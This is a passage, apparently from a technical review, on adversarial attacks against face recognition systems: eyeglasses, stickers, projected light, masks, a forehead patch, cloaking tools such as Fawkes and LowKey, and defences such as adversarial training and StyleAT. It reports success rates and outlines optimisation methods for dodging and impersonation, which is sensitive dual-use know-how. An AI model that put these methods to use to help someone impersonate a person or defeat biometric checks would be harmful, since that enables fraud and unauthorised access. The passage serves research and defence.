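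The experiment provides almost no evidence about transfer to unseen models. Sharif and colleagues did attack the commercial service Face++, but only with digitally added glasses, and they adjusted the colours using the service's responses, so the perturbations did not have to transfer. They also mention that randomly coloured glasses immediately achieved dodging on several images, so at least some of the dodging required no optimisation.

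### From digital tests to the camera

Four years later, Shen and colleagues tested printed stickers on ten student volunteers. Their method, FaceAdv, had full access to each system it attacked, so this was not a transfer test either. Each system combined a well-known face network with a newly trained classifier. The volunteers faced the camera from half a metre away, and each tried to impersonate three people.

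| Network | Dodging, digital | Dodging, physical | Impersonation, digital | Impersonation, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84% | 75% | 63% | 4% |
| CosFace | 100% | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 95% | 54% |

Dodging worked almost as well in front of a camera, but the average impersonation success rate fell from 82% to 29%. The same geometry that makes dodging transfer better between networks may explain the difference, with errors in printing and placement changing the direction in which the perturbation moves the embedding.

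The success rates in the physical tests are probably less precise than they look. Shen and colleagues describe them as shares of about 3,300 video frames, but the impersonation rates are all multiples of 1/24 and the dodging rates are all multiples of 1/8. That pattern would fit a test with eight volunteers in which each attempt was scored once, as a success or a failure. ArcFace's 4% would then be one success in 24 attempts.

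ArcFace was less resistant when the volunteers turned their heads 20 degrees to the right. Impersonation rose to 29%, because most of the stickers were on the left side of the face and now pointed towards the camera. The most effective sticker positions differed among the three networks, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that face networks can rely on different parts of the face.

Shen and colleagues also tested the eyeglass method from *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), the successor to the 2016 work. It worked on VGG Face, as originally reported, but physical impersonation never succeeded on ArcFace, CosFace or FaceNet, and dodging succeeded 50% to 63% of the time. Shen and colleagues attribute the failed impersonations to the small area of the frames and to the much larger collections of faces the newer networks were trained on. They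 were testing a rival team's method and may have reproduced it poorly, but its success on VGG Face makes that less likely.

### Projected light

Nguyen and colleagues used a projector to cast a pattern onto the attacker's face. In their main experiment, 25 people tried to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson. The white-box attacks succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts on FaceNet and 21 of 25 on SphereFace. The only test of transfer used patterns computed on FaceNet against a commercial system, and they fooled it in 15 of 25 attempts.

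That 60% is the best evidence here that a physical impersonation can transfer, but with only 25 attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. The system recorded each person for about 30 seconds while he moved his head naturally, and an attempt succeeded if a single video frame matched. By that standard, even the least successful eyeglasses, which fooled the network in 16% of photographs before the threshold, would almost certainly succeed at least once in 30 independent video frames. The rule is realistic for a door system that checks frames until one matches, but it means the 60% can't be compared with the rates for glasses and stickers.

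The threshold accepted only one stranger in 10,000, so chance matches over half a minute are unlikely to explain the result. Projecting an unrelated pattern would still have been a useful control. The lighting was constant, and the researchers calibrated the projector for the room beforehand. The attack could fail if the ambient light was strong or if the projection covered so much of the face that the system no longer detected a face.

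*Invisible Mask* (2018) had earlier used infrared light, which cameras can record but people cannot see. It reports a success rate of over 70% in finding adversarial examples that infrared could produce. Shen and colleagues point out that many cameras have filters that block infrared.

### A pattern on a face mask

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) ran the best-controlled of these experiments in *Adversarial Mask*. They optimised a single pattern over photographs of 100 people, to prevent recognition of anyone who wore it, and printed it on a fabric face mask. Thirty participants walked along a corridor past a security camera. The system used a 100-layer ArcFace network and counted a person as identified if it recognised them in at least seven of ten successive frames. It failed to identify 29 of the 30 participants when they wore the adversarial mask, and at most five when they wore any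 control mask.

The system recognised people in 75% of frames without a mask, 53% with a plain blue mask, about 30% with a mask printed with the lower half of an ordinary man's or woman's face, and 5.7% with the optimised fabric mask. Covering the face, showing someone else's features and optimising the pattern therefore each lowered recognition by 20 to 25 percentage points. The optimised patterns also looked like faces, usually male ones, so they probably worked partly by imitating another person's face more effectively than the printed masks did.

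In digital tests, the pattern transferred to networks other than the one used to make it. Without a mask, the average cosine between a photograph's embedding and the same person's stored embedding was about 0.7. A mask made on the 100-layer network reduced it to 0.17 on a 50-layer version and 0.18 on a 34-layer version, but only to 0.28 on an 18-layer version. Transfer was less even between networks trained with different losses. A mask made on a network trained with the MagFace loss reduced the cosine to 0.07 on that network, 0.20 on a CosFace network and 0.26 on an ArcFace network.

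Zolfi and colleagues also compared the corridor footage with embeddings from other networks and reported a similar effect. But all nine of their networks are ResNets. *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five face recognition systems that covers both pixel changes and accessories, found that knowing the architecture helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing the training data, so transfer between ResNets is a fairly easy test. The attack was also limited to dodging.

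One simple proposed defence is to digitally paste a plain blue mask over whatever mask the person is wearing. On the corridor footage, this raised recognition from 5.7% to 57%, about the same as for a real blue mask. The system can't use the covered part of the face, but a plain mask would hide that part anyway.

### The forehead patch of 2025

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested transfer between less similar networks. They built a grey patch for the forehead using only an ArcFace network's similarity scores, not its gradients, and tried it on FaceNet. Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

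It is odd for an attack to work better on an unseen network than on the one it was made for. The digital controls suggest why. They give the share of same-person pairs in LFW that no longer matched:

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Patch optimised on ArcFace | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

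On ArcFace, nearly all of the effect came from optimisation. On FaceNet, a picture of someone else's forehead caused 68% of the matches to fail, and optimisation added only 18 points. The transfer to SphereFace is more convincing because optimisation added 41 points, but the physical test did not include this network.

The physical test did not include the control patches, so it can't show how much of FaceNet's failure the optimised pattern caused. It also used a different measure of success. The system compared each frame with photographs of the wearer and of thousands of strangers, and a frame counted as misidentified if a stranger matched it better than the wearer did. Misidentification becomes easier as the number of strangers grows, and the rates were higher with the larger of the two collections.

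### Laboratory conditions and liveness checks

All these people cooperated with the researchers, and the main test of each attack used at most 30 of them. This is typical of the field. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers published between 2016 and 2024. They list 26 studies that tested attacks in a laboratory and only four that used complete systems, such as phones and payment apps, in uncontrolled conditions. They also note that attacks usually target older models. Even the 2025 patch was tried only on networks introduced between 2015 and 2019, and Kaznacheev and colleagues leave open whether it would work on commercial systems or vision transformers. They add that a human observer would probably notice it.

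A face recognition system that unlocks a phone or approves a payment may also run a liveness check, which tests whether the face in front of the camera is a live person's or a photograph or mask. According to Sharif and colleagues, such checks stop most attacks that use printed photographs or 3D-printed masks. A person wearing patterned glasses might pass a check for blinking or head movement, because the face is live, but a check for printed surfaces could still detect the glasses.

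None of these experiments tested whether the attack would pass a liveness check. Shen and colleagues kept their stickers small partly in the hope that they would. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that checks designed for fixed objects would miss projected light, but left the question for later work. The lack of testing matters mostly for impersonation. Liveness checks are less useful for surveillance cameras that film people walking past, so the results for the face mask, which is only meant to hide its wearer, depend less on passing one.

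## Perturbed photos against retrained and hardened face models

In most of the transfer tests so far, the attacked network already existed when the attacker computed the perturbation. But a photo posted online may outlast the networks it was altered to fool, so someone who alters photos to stay out of a face search engine needs the perturbation to work on networks that do not exist yet, including some trained to resist it.

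### Cloaking photos before posting them

By 2020 Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web and built a system that identified people by their faces. Cloaking is a response to such systems in which people add small perturbations to their photos before posting them. They hope that a system built on those photos will later fail to recognise them, for example in street camera footage. This reverses the dodging attacks described earlier, because the perturbation is in the reference photo and the face in front of the camera is unaltered.

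Cloaking can work in two ways, depending on what the company does with the photos. If it trains a network on them, the network may learn to associate a person's name with features of the perturbation, which the real face lacks. If it uses an already trained network and only stores the embedding of each photo, the perturbation moves the stored embedding away from the embedding of an unaltered photo of the same person.

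*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) corrupted a face recogniser's training by perturbing photos of the people to be protected. The perturbations were made with a network pretrained on WebFace and were limited to 8 brightness steps. A recogniser trained on these photos identified those people only 8% of the time, half the rate with an earlier method. This fits the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks also learned from perturbations that people can hardly see.

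Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced the best-known cloaking tool. Fawkes first picks another person, T, whose average embedding is far from the user's. For each of the user's photos x, it takes a photo x_T of T and searches for the perturbation η that solves

minimise ‖Φ(x + η) − Φ(x_T)‖₂ subject to a limit on visible change,

where Φ is the surrogate's embedding. A classifier trained on the cloaked photos learns to look for the user near T. A new, unaltered photo lands in the user's real position, and the classifier gives it the name of whoever else is nearby. This requires other people to be nearby. Protection was 68% when the classifier knew only two people and over 99% when it knew more than six.

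Shan and colleagues report complete protection when the surrogate and the tracker's network compute the same embeddings. With different networks, ordinary surrogates worked less well, but adversarially trained ones restored protection to at least 95%. The same change made a large difference on commercial services:

| Service | Protection, ordinary surrogate | Protection, adversarially trained surrogate |
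|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

These figures come from one team member, who uploaded 50 cloaked photos and tested each service on 32 unaltered ones. They show that cloaking can work on these services, but not how often it would work for other faces.

*LowKey* (2021), a later tool, computes its perturbations on several face networks at once and suits systems that store embeddings. Its creators call it highly effective against commercial services, but say that it does not protect people every time and that systems built to be robust may get around it. LowKey and Fawkes are more alike than their mechanisms suggest, because both move embeddings and Fawkes was tested on an Amazon service that, according to Shan and colleagues, compares photos without training on them.

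### The order of moves

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no cloaking tool can give lasting protection. Once a company has copied a photo, the user can't change its perturbation, but the company can retrain or replace its network at any time and run the new one on the old photos. A cloak therefore has to fool every network built while the face stays recognisable, whereas the company needs only one network that resists the cloaks already in its collection.

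When someone wears adversarial glasses or tries to pass a face check, the operator has to commit to a network first, and the attacker can adapt to it. The objection therefore applies to cloaking but not to dodging or impersonation in general.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, 0.3 (July 2020) and 1.0 (April 2021), on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person cloaked all of their own photos in the system's collection, and the system identified the person in each new photo by finding the closest stored embedding. They averaged the results over 20 people.

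The tools caused an ordinary network trained on WebFace to make errors on 55% to 77% of the user's new photos, compared with 8% for people who had not cloaked theirs. Shan and colleagues claimed 95%, and the method of recognition probably explains much of the difference. They mostly tested classifiers with a newly trained final layer. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues added such a layer, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors on at least 93% of photos.

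How much an uncloaked photo weakens protection also depends on the recognition method. In tests by Shan and colleagues, protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's photos were uncloaked. In tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a single uncloaked photo broke the protection. A search for the closest embedding needs only one good match, however many cloaked photos lie far away. Most people already have uncloaked photos online, and a company could use only photos posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

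### Retraining on the cloaks

Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can run them on any faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked photos of up to 265 of the celebrities and fine-tuned a WebFace network for 500 steps to give each person's cloaked and unaltered photos the same name. The network then recognised other people who had cloaked their photos about as well as it recognised people who had not. It had received some adversarial training before the experiment, which may have contributed to the result.

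Training a face model to resist cloaks is easier than ordinary adversarial training. The ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on perturbations computed on other networks remained vulnerable to perturbations computed on the trained networks themselves. That weakness doesn't matter here, because nobody can recompute the cloaks on the retrained face model. A cloaking tool could secretly and randomly vary the cloaks for each user, so that a model's resistance to one person's cloaks would not carry over to another's, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem.

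Cloaks are also easy to detect. A small image classifier trained on photos of 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 other people, with very few false alarms, for both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes. A detector trained only on Fawkes detected LowKey photos with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes photos.

### Waiting for a better network

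A company may not need to know about cloaking at all if newer networks happen to resist it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues first tested this on ImageNet. They computed perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps on four networks that were current in 2015 and tried them on 14 others, including these:

| Network | Published | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
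| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 44% |
| ViT-16 (a vision transformer) | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The newest network still lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on the perturbed photographs, so the conclusion that adversarial examples do not transfer across time overstates the result. Resistance also depends on training as well as age. The two ResNeXt networks from May 2019 have the same architecture and were equally accurate on unaltered photographs, but different training left one 18 points more accurate on the perturbed ones. The 2026 attacks on Grok, Gemini and other commercial systems, which used public CLIP models as surrogates, are further evidence that a perturbation can fool systems very different from its surrogates.

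The face results are mixed too. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate of only one network, its own surrogate. Version 1.0 made its new surrogate err on every photo. It also worked on FaceNet, VGG-Face and an ArcFace network, but not on MagFace or a version of CLIP adapted to faces. LowKey worked on all the standard face networks, including MagFace, but failed on the adapted CLIP.

The CLIP experiment is the most informative about what makes a network resistant. Without any training on faces, CLIP named 83% of unaltered photos correctly, and LowKey raised its error rate only from 17% to 29%. Fine-tuning on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of the resistance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then averaged the two sets of weights:

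θ = 0.6 × θ(fine-tuned) + 0.4 × θ(original).

The combined network had an error rate of 8% without cloaks and 16% under LowKey, so the cloaks added only about 8 points. Specialising in faces seems to have led the network to learn the fragile cues that other face networks use, as the shared-feature account of transfer would predict.

These experiments don't cleanly test whether cloaks transfer to later networks. Fawkes 1.0 is newer than both networks that resisted it, since CLIP came out in January 2021 and MagFace in March. LowKey appeared in the same month as CLIP. Fawkes 0.3 is older than both networks, but it also failed on networks built from older methods. The experiments do show that some differently trained networks resist cloaks, which is enough for the practical argument because a company can choose a network of any age.

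### Answers to the objection, and newer tools

Shan and colleagues conceded in the original paper that Fawkes was not future-proof, though they expected cloaking to improve along with face recognition. Better cloaking can protect only photos that nobody has copied yet. Fawkes 1.0 had fooled one network every time, but when a user cloaked half of his photos with version 0.3 and the rest with version 1.0, that network made errors on only 6% of new photos.

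A stronger cloak might last longer. Shan and colleagues tested an adversarially trained surrogate against a tracker whose network had received far more adversarial training, and protection fell to 64%. Allowing a more visible perturbation restored it to 100%. But users would have to choose the stronger cloak before posting, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that users usually can't check whether it works on a private system.

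A defender of cloaking could also reasonably argue that temporary protection has some value for photos that people would have posted anyway, particularly against a company that makes no effort to adapt. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry more about people who post photos only because they trust the cloak and end up with less privacy than before.

*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for concealing identity, describes methods that edit finished images as the most widely adopted and the most vulnerable to re-identification. It also finds that the field needs standard benchmarks, so protection rates for different tools are hard to compare. Croft and colleagues found that LowKey can lose much of its effect when a system uses a different face detector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used faces that were already cropped and aligned, so this problem did not affect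 the cloaks.

### Training a face network to resist

A company can also harden its network against perturbations in general. Kilany and Mahfouz divide the defences into two kinds. Some change how the network learns, mainly through adversarial training, and others process the photo first to detect, filter or remove a perturbation. Yang and colleagues compared nine networks with defences of both kinds in RobFR.

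Adversarial training needs a loss to attack, and a face system that compares embeddings has no class scores. Yang and colleagues solve this by keeping the class layer during training. If W contains the class layer's weights and f computes the embedding, the problem is

min over θ, W of the average of [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of J(W, f(x + η), y) ].

The inner attack tries to make the network misidentify a training photo. The outer step adjusts the whole network so that the photo's embedding stays close to the right person's class weights despite the attack. Yang and colleagues trained on WebFace, limiting the attack to 8 brightness levels and nine steps, then removed the class layer. An attack on the network in use changes the distance between two photos of people who may not be in the training data, so the network never trains against the kind of attack it will face.

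The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs and the median perturbation, in brightness steps, needed to fool it. The last column gives the root-mean-square change under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches directly for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Dodging, max norm | Impersonation, max norm | Dodging, root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
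| None (15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
| PGD training with ArcFace's loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |
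| PGD training with AM-Softmax | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 |

Adversarial training made the networks roughly six to ten times harder to fool under the max norm, but they misjudged between 9% and 15% of unaltered pairs, compared with 0.3% for the best undefended networks. Few operators would accept that many errors. Adversarial training reduced accuracy more with the losses designed for faces than with plain cross-entropy, although those losses help undefended networks tell people apart.

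In the last column, the network with JPEG compression is about as vulnerable as the undefended networks, although it looks more robust in the max-norm columns. With compression, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded with perturbations 45% smaller than the iterative attack needed under the same norm, compared with only 3% to 9% smaller on the undefended networks. Compression seems mainly to have disrupted the iterative attack, without making the network much more robust. Random resizing and padding did better with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker could average gradients over many random versions of the photo, as several transfer attacks already do.

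### Training against changes of appearance

A network that resists small pixel changes may not resist other kinds of change, such as the shifted facial features in the experiments of Dabouei and colleagues. In *STYLEAT* (September 2026), Shapira, Cohen and colleagues therefore train networks on altered appearances, such as an older face, a different pose or new lighting.

Their attack, BoundStyle, uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. BoundStyle finds a code l that reproduces the photo, then looks for a change δ to the code, with a 2-norm of at most β, that minimises the similarity between

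f(G(l + δ)) and f(xʳ),

where G is the generator and xʳ is the stored photo. It works like PGD, but its steps change the code instead of the pixels.

StyleAT, the defence, fine-tunes a trained face network on three kinds of input: unaltered photos, photos altered by a quick three-step version of BoundStyle, and altered photos with pixel perturbations added. It uses a triplet loss like FaceNet's, with no class layer, to compare each altered photo with another photo of the same person and with the most similar photo of anyone else in the batch. This trains the network directly on the comparison an attacker will try to disrupt.

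Shapira and colleagues hardened two networks, a ResNet and a RepVGG, and tested them on 216 pairs of photos from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, with match thresholds set to accept 1% of pairs showing different people. They also tested the networks against DiffPrivate, a 2025 privacy tool that edits faces with a diffusion model and was not used in training. The table shows how often the ResNet still matched the altered photo to the right person when the attacker had full access to the network. The last column shows how often 181 volunteers recognised the two photos in such pairs as the same person, across both collections.

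| Attack and budget | LFW, ordinary | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, ordinary | VGG-Face, StyleAT | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | about 85% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% | 64.8% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 48.2% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% | 33.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% | 54.9% |
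| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% | 47.0% |

StyleAT helped at every budget, without the loss of accuracy that Yang and colleagues found, although a test on 216 pairs would miss a small loss. The gains almost disappeared for the strongest attacks on VGG-Face, but those attacks changed the faces so much that people usually failed to recognise them. Even the ordinary ResNet matched more BoundStyle photos than the volunteers did at every budget, so many of its failures hardly count as adversarial examples in the usual sense.

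The same problem affects the paper's measure of transfer. For each surrogate, Shapira and colleagues divide the success rate on every other network by the success rate on the surrogate, then average the ratios. A score of 1 means that, on average, the attack succeeds as often on the other networks as on the surrogate. Across seven undefended networks, at the largest budgets, BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, compared with 0.43 and 0.68 for DiffPrivate. BoundStyle probably transfers so well partly because it makes the face look like someone else's, which should mislead any good recogniser. DiffPrivate's sensitivity to JPEG compression and similar filters suggests that it also adds fine pixel noise, which is more likely to exploit weaknesses specific to the surrogate.

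### Old perturbations on hardened networks

Shapira and colleagues also computed attacks on the undefended networks and tried them on the hardened versions. This resembles the situation of someone who protected a photo before the company hardened its network. With DiffPrivate at its largest budget, the undefended RepVGG matched 38.0% of the altered LFW photos. The hardened version matched 88.9% of the same photos, so most of the protection was lost in transfer. The hardened version was still vulnerable to new edits computed on it directly, and matched only 50.0% of the photos altered that way.

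An attacker might do better with a hardened surrogate. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates worked far better than ordinary ones against adversarially trained networks. The closest equivalent for faces is the test in which Fawkes still gave 64% protection against a heavily trained tracker. Shapira and colleagues did not report transfer from one hardened network to another. They also tested only dodging, so their results are little evidence of whether an impersonation would transfer to a hardened network.

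In RobFR's white-box tests, an iterative attack with full access to the PGD-trained network needed pixel changes of more than 10 brightness steps for half of the pairs. This suggests that a transferred perturbation of 8 steps, the budget in RobFR's main transfer tests, would fail on most pairs.

Testing whether perturbations transfer to later face networks needs a different experiment. Researchers would have to cloak a set of photos once, keep the files unchanged, and test them on each year's new networks with the same detector and false accept rate. They would also need to test new networks trained on old data and old architectures trained on new data, because the comparisons so far cannot separate a network's age from how its developers trained it.
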